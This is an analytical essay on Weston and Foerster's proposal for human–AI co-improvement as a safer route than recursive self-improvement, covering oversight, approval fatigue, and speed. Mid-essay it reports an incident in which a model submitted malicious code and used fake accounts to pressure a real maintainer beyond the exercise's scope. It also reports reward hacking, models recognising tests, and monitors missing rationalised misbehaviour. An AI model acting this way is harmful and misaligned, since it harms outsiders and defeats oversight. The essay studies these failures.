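# Weston and Foerster on Human–AI Co-Improvement and Co-Superintelligence

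## What Weston and Foerster propose

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers build AI systems that do AI research with human researchers, so that each side makes the other better at it. They call this co-improvement. They think it would lead to superintelligence, or AI more capable than people, sooner and more safely than the usual goal of building AI that improves itself without people.

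Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at practically all intellectual tasks. Many researchers expect AI to reach this level through self-improvement, in which it improves itself without people. This can range from adjusting the numbers inside its own network (its weights) to rewriting its own code. In the extreme form, recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs a better one, and so on. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and many other AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement. Many safety experts fear it because nobody knows whether alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values, would progress as fast as the systems' other abilities. Failed alignment results in misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

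### The paper and its authors

Weston and Foerster wrote the paper at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, posted it on 5 December 2025 and revised it on 14 December. It is a position paper of a few pages, with two tables and no experiments. They note in the acknowledgements that AI helped to make it. Some months earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written of "glimpses" of the company's AI systems improving themselves, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*.

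Both authors have built such systems. Weston helped to make a language model that judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write answers and judge them, then trained it on those judgements. After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and judging answers, and it outscored Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The team took people out of the judging because human judgement might limit how good a model could become, and they thought a superhuman agent would need superhuman feedback.

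Foerster is a co-author of The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* as a pipeline for an entire research project. It comes up with ideas, drops those too close to existing work, writes and runs the code, and writes and reviews the paper. Weston and Foerster have thus both worked toward taking people out of the loop, which they warn against.

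### What counts as self-improvement

Weston and Foerster use the term "self-improvement" broadly. In one of their two tables, they sort self-improving systems by what the system may change: its parameters (also called weights), training data, objective (the score that training increases), architecture (the layout of the network) or overall code.

| Step | What the system changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
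| Ordinary training | Parameters | Gradient descent, which nudges the weights so as to reduce the error on a given set of data |
| Learning from its own output | Parameters, training data | STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning and trains on the attempts that ended in a right answer |
| Setting its own tasks | Parameters, training data | Absolute Zero, in which a model invents problems and practises on them |
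| Judging itself | Parameters, training data, objective | Weston's self-rewarding model |
| Changing its own algorithm or architecture | Parameters, objective, architecture, overall code | AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for better algorithms by rewriting code |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps |

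A seventh row covers journalists' and companies' looser use of the word, with a question mark under each of the five headings.

The middle column amounts to a list of decisions that researchers hand over. In ordinary training people pick the data, the objective and the architecture, and the system only finds the weights. By recursive self-improvement they pick nothing. (The handover does not run in strict order. Weston and Foerster leave training data unmarked for systems that change their own architecture, although they mark it for simpler ones.)

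Weston and Foerster object to removing people from the research itself, that is, from choosing what to build and judging whether it worked. They cannot be against everything in their table, since the top row includes nearly all of machine learning. A team that adopted their proposal would still train by gradient descent, and would probably also use synthetic data and AI judges, which Weston and Foerster call standard building blocks of the leading models.

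In a later survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw that line more sharply. They sorted 1,250 papers and separated bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard such as a test suite, from the open-ended kind, where the system also changes the standard. Nearly everything they found was bounded, usually with a person auditing the results. Weston and Foerster's warnings make most sense for the open-ended kind, which they called "currently theoretical" in December 2025. That description is now slightly out of date. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but also that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. People there still set the goals but increasingly leave the method to Claude.

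### Co-improvement and co-superintelligence

In co-improvement, people build the first system and then work with it on every further improvement. Weston and Foerster call this a bidirectional collaboration in which "each improves the other's ability & understanding over time". People help the AI become more capable, while the AI helps them think, advance research and do more outside research.

When Weston and Foerster wrote, people did most AI research. Under their proposal, AI would take on more of it as it improved, and they expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions". They still expect joint research to be safer, because people who take part at every step can steer it, and faster, because human researchers and current AI are good at different things.

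Weston and Foerster call their goal co-superintelligence, by which they mean AI helping people to reach abilities beyond those they now have. The term emphasises what people gain, but Weston and Foerster still expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as the rival programme would. The two camps therefore disagree about the route, and about how much people will have steered and learned by the time such a system exists. Eventually, Weston and Foerster would like the collaboration to spread from AI research to research of every kind.

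### Twelve activities and one invented project

The other table sets out a research programme of twelve activities, six of which form a cycle. Suppose, for example, that a researcher and an AI system want to fix a language model that forgets corrections. Early in a long conversation, the user corrects the meeting day to Tuesday, but forty messages later the model writes Monday.

The researcher and the AI start by identifying the problem. The AI reads and sorts thousands of failed conversations, and the researcher chooses to work on forgotten corrections because little earlier work deals with them. Next they build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a score. They agree on what counts as remembering, the AI drafts five hundred conversations, and the researcher reads a sample and discards those with unclear corrections. Then they look for a method. The AI suggests a dozen, including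 extra training on conversations full of corrections and a notepad where the model stores them. The researcher remembers a colleague who worked for a summer on something very like the notepad without success.

So they design an experiment around the training data. It includes an ablation, a run that leaves out one ingredient to see what it contributed, and a comparison model that gets the same amount of extra training on ordinary conversations. During execution, the AI writes most of the code and starts the runs, and the researcher stops one whose scores look too good. In the error analysis, the AI reviews every case left in the benchmark and the researcher reviews thirty. They find that the repaired model now keeps applying corrections the user has since taken back, so they begin the cycle again with this new problem.

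The division of labour in this story is invented, like the rest of it. For nearly every activity, Weston and Foerster write only that people and AI do it jointly. The exception is error analysis, where they expect AI to supply the scale. They don't say who decides which problem to pursue when the researcher and the AI disagree.

Four more activities surround the cycle. People and AI work together on safety and alignment, including the values and "constitutions" (written principles for a model's conduct) that they then test through the same six steps. In the example, somebody would have to decide whether a model should keep a false correction, a question of values that the benchmark score would not reflect. People and AI also design the computing infrastructure, turn results into products or other real-world uses, and write up the work. An eleventh activity extends the partnership to groups,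 with AI gathering viewpoints, structuring the debate and looking for consensus. The twelfth, greater intelligence in both people and AI, seems more like the goal of the other eleven than an activity.

Weston and Foerster ask developers for something fairly modest. Developers put a lot of effort into AI coding skills in particular, and those skills improved. Weston and Foerster want similar effort for research collaboration skills, the abilities an AI needs to do research with people, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors jointly. Developers would first create benchmarks to measure these skills, then training data and training methods to raise the scores. Weston and Foerster contrast their aim of better research with "AI scientist" systems that speed up the production of papers, and the systems they cite include Foerster's own.

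They don't name such a benchmark, though, and building one looks harder than it was for coding. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it may take years to find out whether a collaboration improved a piece of research. A quicker score invites reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting how the scoring works instead of doing the task. For example, an AI that learned to make its human partner feel productive could score very well on a badly built test of collaboration.

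### Three cases

Weston and Foerster's term "co-improvement" combines three conditions. Somebody must have built the AI for joint research, people must take part throughout, and both the people and the AI must become more capable. Work can meet some of these conditions but not others, so it is not always clear whether it counts as co-improvement.

A researcher who writes an experiment with a coding assistant takes part throughout, but the assistant's makers built it for coding, and it may not improve in the process. Weston and Foerster discuss this case under the objection that everyone is already doing co-improvement. They grant that such tools help "to some degree" and that general progress gives models some research skills as a by-product, but answer that deliberate training would achieve more. This is a fair answer about the AI, but it leaves out the researcher, who may finish sooner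 and understand less. One Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", after long stretches in which Claude had done the work. If human understanding has to grow, heavy use of a coding assistant can fail to meet the definition of co-improvement even while research speeds up.

A system that writes papers unaided, such as The AI Scientist, falls outside co-improvement. Lu and colleagues gave the system the theme of a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference and submitted three of its papers, with the organisers' consent. One scored 6.33 on average, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. (The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers reached the standard of the main conference.) People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but changed nothing in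 the text or the code. Lu and colleagues maintain that without this selection the same papers would have appeared among others, at greater cost. Selecting outputs is a human contribution, but it doesn't make the research a joint project. It is less obvious that the system improves *itself*, since it writes papers about machine learning while the models inside it stay the same. It belongs in the table of self-improvement only if AI research done by AI counts as AI improving itself, as Weston and Foerster evidently think it does. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper Weston co-wrote, likewise equates self-improvement with the work of autoresearch agents, which are AI agents that carry out a long research task from start to finish on their own.

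The definitions are hard to apply when an agent chooses the problem, designs and runs the experiments, and interprets the results, while a person approves each step. Weston and Foerster define self-improvement as having no human in the loop, so this case doesn't qualify. It even falls at the most human end of Chen and colleagues' scheme, "human-in-the-loop", because a person reviews every change. Yet it is hardly co-improvement either, because the person contributes only a veto. She need not bring ideas to the work or learn anything from it, and after many approvals she may not be reading very closely.

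Laboratories are moving towards something like this, although they leave more for people to do. At OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers run several coding agents at once, while people set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop or deploy. Definitions differ on whether such an arrangement counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune describes recursive self-improvement as AI building the next generation of models with "little human intervention", which could include an agent with a human approver. Anthropic's narrower definition excludes this, because it reserves the term for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously.

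So neither definition covers the cases between them. Weston and Foerster set no minimum for what people must contribute and no test for whether their understanding has grown. They also don't specify whether the term applies to a single project or to the whole policy of a laboratory, which might run some research jointly and automate the rest. Li and colleagues partly address these gaps with a scale. In their experiments, agents built benchmarks with human input that ranged from nothing, to one sentence of intent, to a detailed specification with hand-picked sources. At the highest level, a person also wrote instructions between rounds. The scale has no level for mere approval. Its levels rise with the amount of direction a person gives, which is probably close to what the original definition was meant to capture.

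### The opposing view

Weston and Foerster first cite David Silver and Richard Sutton for the other side. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) hold that AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human data. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with "grounded" rewards that come from the world rather than from an expert's opinion of a proposed action. Such rewards could be exam results for a tutoring agent or carbon dioxide readings for a climate agent. Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more.

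Weston and Foerster infer that this programme involves little cooperation with humans. They quote Silver and Sutton as saying that agents will "autonomously design and conduct experiments" and that autonomy leaves "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". Both quotations are accurate, but the second omits the words "By default", with which Silver and Sutton begin the passage. Elsewhere in the essay, they describe what could change the default. A user might set a goal such as getting fitter, which would determine how the reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would correct the reward over time. An agent set on making paperclips could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that real-world trials take time, which may put "a natural brake" on self-improvement, and they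 concede that none of this guarantees alignment.

When those pages are taken into account, the contrast is narrower than Weston and Foerster make it, but it remains. People in the era of experience set goals and complain when things go wrong, as customers do, but they do not design experiments with the agent.

Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent whose reward depends on human judgement cannot discover strategies that the human judge undervalues, so human judgement limits what the agent can achieve. Weston and Foerster do not answer this argument. Weston had raised much the same worry in co-authored work on self-rewarding models. In co-improvement, a good idea may never be tested because it looks bad to the researcher. Co-improvement partly avoids this problem because ideas in joint research are judged by experiment rather than by the researcher's opinion. But somebody still chooses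 which experiments to run, and if that is always a person, human judgement still limits to some extent what the research can discover.

The other opponent is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine. Weston and Foerster quote him as an example of those who see little role for people once self-improvement succeeds: AI will colonise the galaxy, and "Humans are not going to play a big role there, but that's ok." The quotation is genuine; it comes from a 2016 talk and also appears in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. In context, though, "there" means outer space. Schmidhuber was talking about self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and an expansion over millions of years, not directly about whether people should take part in AI research. Weston and Foerster describe his view correctly, but a better source for it is TelecomTV's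 *Moonshot*, an undated report of another appearance. In that appearance he starts from AI that learns to improve its own learning algorithm, and goes on to an AI civilisation that sets its own goals and expands where people cannot follow.

Weston and Foerster reply that people should always remain "a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of all decisions. They also expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so this can hardly be a forecast. If AI no longer needs human researchers, they will be necessary only because someone has insisted on it. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, saw this difficulty in *Import AI 437*, within three days of the paper's appearance. He called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and answered "Perhaps" to his own question of whether researchers who could see automated AI research coming were "grasping for a world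 that is unlikely to exist".

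## The argument that joint research is safer

Weston and Foerster never lay out their safety argument step by step. Their scattered remarks on the subject amount to four premises:

1. AI that improves itself without people invites misuse and misalignment.
2. People can still contribute to AI research.
3. People who take part in every step of the research see more of it and can steer it better.
4. AI partners help to solve the safety problems of AI.

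Weston and Foerster conclude that joint research is a safer route to superintelligence than self-improvement. This could be true even if both routes were very dangerous, and the comparison leaves out the option of not building superintelligence for now. In October 2026, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. He recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that one member dropped out because he could not imagine any reasonable list. Weston and Foerster might share this doubt about self-improvement, but they do not ask whether it also applies to their own route, which they expect to end in a system with the same powers.

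### Misuse and misalignment

Weston and Foerster warn that an autonomous system's goal can be misspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the developers care about. Suppose a laboratory tells a system to "solve AI", and the system takes this to mean raising scores on reasoning tests. It might drop the training that teaches its successor to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals never raise those scores. A researcher who worked on the successor would probably notice and could change the goal.

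But researchers misspecify goals too, so a joint project can end up optimizing the wrong score just as an autonomous one can. Clearer instructions sometimes prevent this. In preliminary runs, Li and colleagues found that autoresearch agents rarely hacked their rewards when the instructions prohibited it. The best defense of joint research is that nobody can prohibit every bad shortcut in advance, but people who are present can add a rule they forgot. The case against autonomy then depends on whether those people notice the shortcut in time.

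The argument about misuse is weaker, because the people kept in the loop may include those who would misuse AI. An AI that makes every researcher more capable would also help a researcher who wants to build a weapon. Weston and Foerster could answer that a fully autonomous system needs only one person to start it, while a joint project needs a staff, any of whom might object or resign. They don't make this argument, and it becomes weaker as AI takes over more of the staff's work.

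### What people can still contribute

Human participation can make research safer only if people contribute something to it. Weston and Foerster point to the different strengths of people and AI, and to the time left "before AI eclipses humans in all endeavors". Li and colleagues have since found that detailed human direction still improves what research agents produce, but safety requires more specifically that people be right where the AI is wrong.

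*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone answered 68.9% correctly. A combined system, which chose between the human and AI answers based on each side's confidence, answered 69.3% correctly. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence didn't show which questions to pass to a person. People beat the model on one of the nine question sets, which was about deception, by one question in sixty.

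These people were not experts, and an AI researcher judging an experiment in her own field would presumably do better. But GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the models laboratories now use for research.

The safety argument can hold even under a mild version of Clark's doubt about co-improvement, in which human contributions matter only for a few years. People need to contribute only until the design of later systems is settled. But in that case, people and AI have to solve the hard safety problems while people can still contribute usefully.

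### Taking part and being in control

Weston and Foerster promise people an opportunity to guide research "at each step of the loop", but people could have that opportunity without controlling the research. Conitzer worries that people who only approve what an AI proposes may at some point no longer understand the proposals, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

Conitzer compares them to a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant on bail and sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. If experienced judges already defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, he argues, people will find it very hard to push back against a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

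Conitzer gives no figures on judges, and "ever" is too strong given the results of experiments elsewhere. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a test of an AI assistant for people who review default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who have not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on some, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them.

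Other results are less encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right three times out of four and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, partly because there was three times as much of it to reject. The figures imply that participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were only a little more suspicious of advice that was wrong. Richer interfaces led people to follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

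Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the effect of AI advice that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 17% of the time and got 28% of the answers right. With AI, they declined 1% of the time and got 10% right, while their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Marcoccia and colleagues then paid another group ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one. Those with AI got 17% right, about half the score of those without it.

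In the film quiz, fluent advice weakened people's judgement of when the evidence was too thin for a conclusion. Researchers need the same judgement. The quiz is a poor model of a research project in other ways, because a researcher knows the field and can run another experiment.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect people to get worse at oversight the more they do it. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who rarely do the work also lose the skills they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

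The best defence of co-improvement comes from the same paper, in which Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators lose track of a situation as they turn from active participants into passive processors of information. Co-improvement requires active participants. A researcher who chose the problem, argued about the benchmark and read thirty failed cases is better placed to doubt a result than someone who sees only a request for approval. All the experiments above tested people who received advice or answers, not people who had spent months on a shared project, so they are stronger evidence against relying on Conitzer's approvers than against relying on Weston and Foerster's researchers.

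However, as AI takes on more of the work, nothing in the proposal prevents a researcher who designs experiments this year from merely approving them next year. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately pausing an agent's work, rotating overseers and using routines that preserve the overseers' skills. A laboratory could also expand the benchmarks for research collaboration skills by planting mistakes in the AI's work and counting how many its human partner catches. These measures would slow the research, although Weston and Foerster promise speed as well as safety.

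### Capability and safety

Weston and Foerster's hopes for AI partners rest partly on their claim that many of today's harms are due to models "not being capable enough". Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They think jailbreaks work because models do not "understand" that somebody is jailbreaking them. If so, research that makes models more capable could also make them safer.

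An incident in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this as a general rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

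Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. At first, this looks like the failure Weston and Foerster describe, in which a model does harm because it misunderstands its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added as many as sixteen pieces of information to the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

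The additions changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from attacking. After about four of them, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all sixteen, it still went on with the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people.

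So Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was harmful, but this did not determine how it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on with the task. Mythos 5 produced these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lower general capability does not explain them.

In a further test with a hundred simulated scenarios, some of the more capable models behaved worse. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to a third party in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refrained, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so a lack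 of capability may have prevented harm in their case.

Later Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, so more capable models don't always attack more. But those models also recognised alignment tests more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine. All of their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, and models may behave differently in AI research.

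Weston and Foerster could reply that acting on what one knows is itself a capability, and that Mythos 5 lacked it. But that would make their claim empty, because any misbehaviour would then count as a lack of capability. A better reply is that they make the claim only about "many" cases. A model that fails to recognise a disguised request, for example, may well need only more capability. Even jailbreaks don't always fit this explanation, though. Conitzer mentions that reasoning models have recently tended to jailbreak themselves.

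### Finding flaws, writing values and proving safety

If capability doesn't bring safety by itself, people and AI have to work on safety directly. Weston and Foerster expect AI partners to help find flaws in AI designs, including their own. For HackBench, Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the commands that amounted to reward hacking in 169 transcripts of AI research. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 64.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of those commands and raises few false alarms.

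An AI reviewer with such a score is useful, but no laboratory should rely on it alone. Motivated reasoning makes the reviewer's job even harder. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model had justified it in its reasoning. Human partners who read that reasoning could also be misled.

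The institute's investigation is also evidence for the other side, since it came fairly close to the joint research that Weston and Foerster want. An automated pipeline produced the hundred scenarios and Opus 5 was the auditor, while people chose the hypotheses and interpreted the results. In the replay, Opus 5's actions differed from its words in the same way as Mythos 5's, yet it still helped expose the problem. An AI partner can be useful in safety research without being fully aligned, provided that people check its work.

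The replay also shows how a jointly written constitution could fail. A team that tested it by asking Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable might have been satisfied with the answers. Weston and Foerster plan to test constitutions by experiment, which avoids this problem as long as the experiments measure what the model does during long tasks.

Weston and Foerster's most ambitious hope is for "provably safe AI", which they think might follow from systems with superhuman skill in the theory of machine learning. A proof would be very valuable because it would not depend on reviewers staying alert or tests being well designed. But it would show only that a system meets a formal definition of safety, which somebody has to write. If the definition leaves out a human need, the system may still be dangerous even though the proof is valid. This is the problem of misspecified goals again. Joint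 research may help people notice what is missing from the definition, but they can't learn what they value from a better theorem-prover.

### Managed openness

Weston and Foerster also argue for publishing the results, because science advances when researchers release reproducible work that others can verify and extend. They regret that several industry labs now publish less. Quoting a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, they warn against using fears of misuse "as an excuse" for more secrecy than safety requires. They accept that some results may be too harmful to release, and call their position managed openness.

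Openness strengthens Weston and Foerster's claim about steering, because outsiders can catch problems that a team has stopped noticing. But openness is separate from co-improvement, since a company could do joint research in secret or publish everything an autonomous system discovers. Openness can also make misuse easier, because a method that helps a careful laboratory build more capable AI will help a careless one too. Weston and Foerster leave the limits on openness to "an ongoing discussion" and do not say who should set them.

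The institute and Anthropic provide a small example of how this could work. A few researchers at each organisation saw the full transcripts of the incident, a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details, and both organisations published their analyses. The institute also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. However, openness about a failure is easier to defend than openness about methods for making AI more capable.

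### What would keep people necessary

Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. If it does, human skill can't be what keeps people "always a necessary" part of decisions. They also hope to augment people, but do not argue that augmented people would keep up with such a system.

A law could require human consent, but people would then be needed only for their signatures, and Conitzer's approvers show that this may be worth little. He doubts that people could stay in the loop if self-improvement took off, even with an AI that tried to help them, because the process might be too fast or the judgements too complex.

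A more promising answer is that people are the authority on what they want. A superintelligence might know far more than they do about how to build a city, but they are still partly the judges of whether they would like to live there. Conitzer's comparison with a dog shows the limits of this answer. A dog can tell its owner whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but it can't usefully advise on a move to Japan or Turkey, because it doesn't understand the choice. If AI came to think in concepts that people lack, people might still have preferences about the results but be unable to judge the decisions that produced them.

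On the most charitable reading, "always a necessary" is a requirement on the design, and Weston and Foerster do not contradict themselves. The final system would be *able* to improve itself, but would do so only when people allowed it, and would explain each choice in terms they could judge. Joint research would be the period in which people learned to build such a system and to recognise whether they had succeeded. People would be necessary because the system and the institutions around it required their consent, much as voters are necessary to a government whose civil servants know more than they do.

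But a system that respects such limits when it could evade them is already aligned. Weston and Foerster's joint researchers would therefore have to solve alignment before AI became too capable for them to supervise. Conitzer makes a similar point against plans to fully automate alignment research. He argues that people's last piece of alignment work would be creating the AI that takes over the research, and he doubts they could do that well at present. Weston and Foerster's plan gives people more time and more capable help to prepare for that step. They do not say what the researchers would have to show before taking it, or who could stop them if they had not shown it.

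## The argument that joint research is faster

Joint research can make superintelligence safer only if laboratories choose it, and a laboratory that expects its rivals to overtake it may refuse a slower route. Weston and Foerster think laboratories won't have to give up speed for safety, because autonomous self-improvement is "not the fastest way" to superintelligence. People and AI are good at different things, so a mixed team can do more than either alone. AI's skills also improve when developers target them, as happened with coding. People found the great advances in AI slowly, after many dead ends. One example is the pairing of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, with AlexNet, a neural network that learned to classify them. Anything that improves research should therefore bring the next advance sooner.

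This argument runs together three claims:

1. People working with AI do research faster than people alone.
2. People working with AI do research faster than AI alone.
3. Effort spent on making AI a better collaborator speeds up research more than the same effort spent on making it autonomous.

The history of ImageNet and AlexNet supports only the claim that joint research is faster than research by people alone. It shows that people search slowly, and an autonomous system might search faster than any team with people in it. The point about targeted skills applies to autonomy too, since developers' work on coding also produced agents that work for hours by themselves. Complementary skills are a better reason, but only while people remain better than AI at something that matters to the research.

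### How much AI speeds people up

Almost everyone agrees that AI helps researchers, but estimates of how much depend on what is counted. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

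METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

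The three figures cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable, but eight times the code seems to have yielded far less than eight times the progress. Anthropic explains such gaps with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If work that only people do takes up a tenth of the time on a project, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If that work takes up a quarter of the time, the limit is four times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review holds up the rest of its work.

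Weston and Foerster want people in all twelve of their research activities, so by Amdahl's law the human work could limit how much AI speeds up research. Joint research can still be faster if people save more time than they add. A researcher may save a week of computing by recognising a hopeless idea in five minutes, but delays the work if they take a day to approve an obviously good one.

### What people add to an agent's work

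Weston's group tested what people add to benchmark creation, one part of research. In the AutoBenchmark experiments, Li and colleagues had an autoresearch agent, based on the language model Muse Spark 1.1, build benchmarks for other autoresearch agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, checked how well several models solved them, and revised the tasks over ten rounds. It aimed for low scores because a benchmark that every model passes doesn't show which models are better. Impossible tasks also produce low scores, so AI judges rejected any version that was incorrect, infeasible or otherwise unsound.

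Without human direction, the agent chose its own topic, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent produced. Li and colleagues then assigned the agent Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built with one sentence of human direction and 65.9 on the version built with detailed direction and hand-picked sources. Detailed direction helped less on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether AI avoids research ideas that have already failed. Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version built with brief direction and 84.4 on the version built with detailed direction.

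The comparison with the unaided agent is weak because it rests on a single run on a different topic, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the topic rather than the lack of direction. Each benchmark has only ten tasks. A person's sources may also have helped more than the instructions did.

SilentTrain Bench is a better comparison. In its tasks, the solver must repair faulty code that makes a model train badly without producing an error message. After five rounds, the agent revising the benchmark had stalled, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues split the run in two at the sixth round. One copy of the agent continued alone, and the other received three pieces of advice: give the solver a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by how the code behaves. Muse Spark ended at 88.1 on the unaided copy's benchmark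 and 64.2 on the advised copy's. A model that was not used in the revisions scored 83.8 and 48.8, respectively.

Everything else was the same in both copies, so the advice probably caused most of the difference, although two continuations of one run could also have diverged by chance. But all three pieces of advice are general, so a laboratory could include them in the instructions for every later agent without needing the person who thought of them. People would then have to keep finding new advice to stay useful.

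Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve, and offer AutoBenchmark as a way to track the change. They measured the difficulty of the benchmarks, not the speed of research. To assess Weston and Foerster's argument, one would want to know how many hours a researcher spent gaining those 24 points, and what else the researcher could have done in that time.

### Research with fewer people

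Elsewhere, agents have done well with much less human help. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share a solution closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

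Anthropic also compared the judgement of models and researchers. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Each side could therefore have corrected some of the other's mistakes, as Weston and Foerster would expect. But Anthropic sorted the moments with hindsight, and a team has to decide whose suggestion is better before it knows the result.

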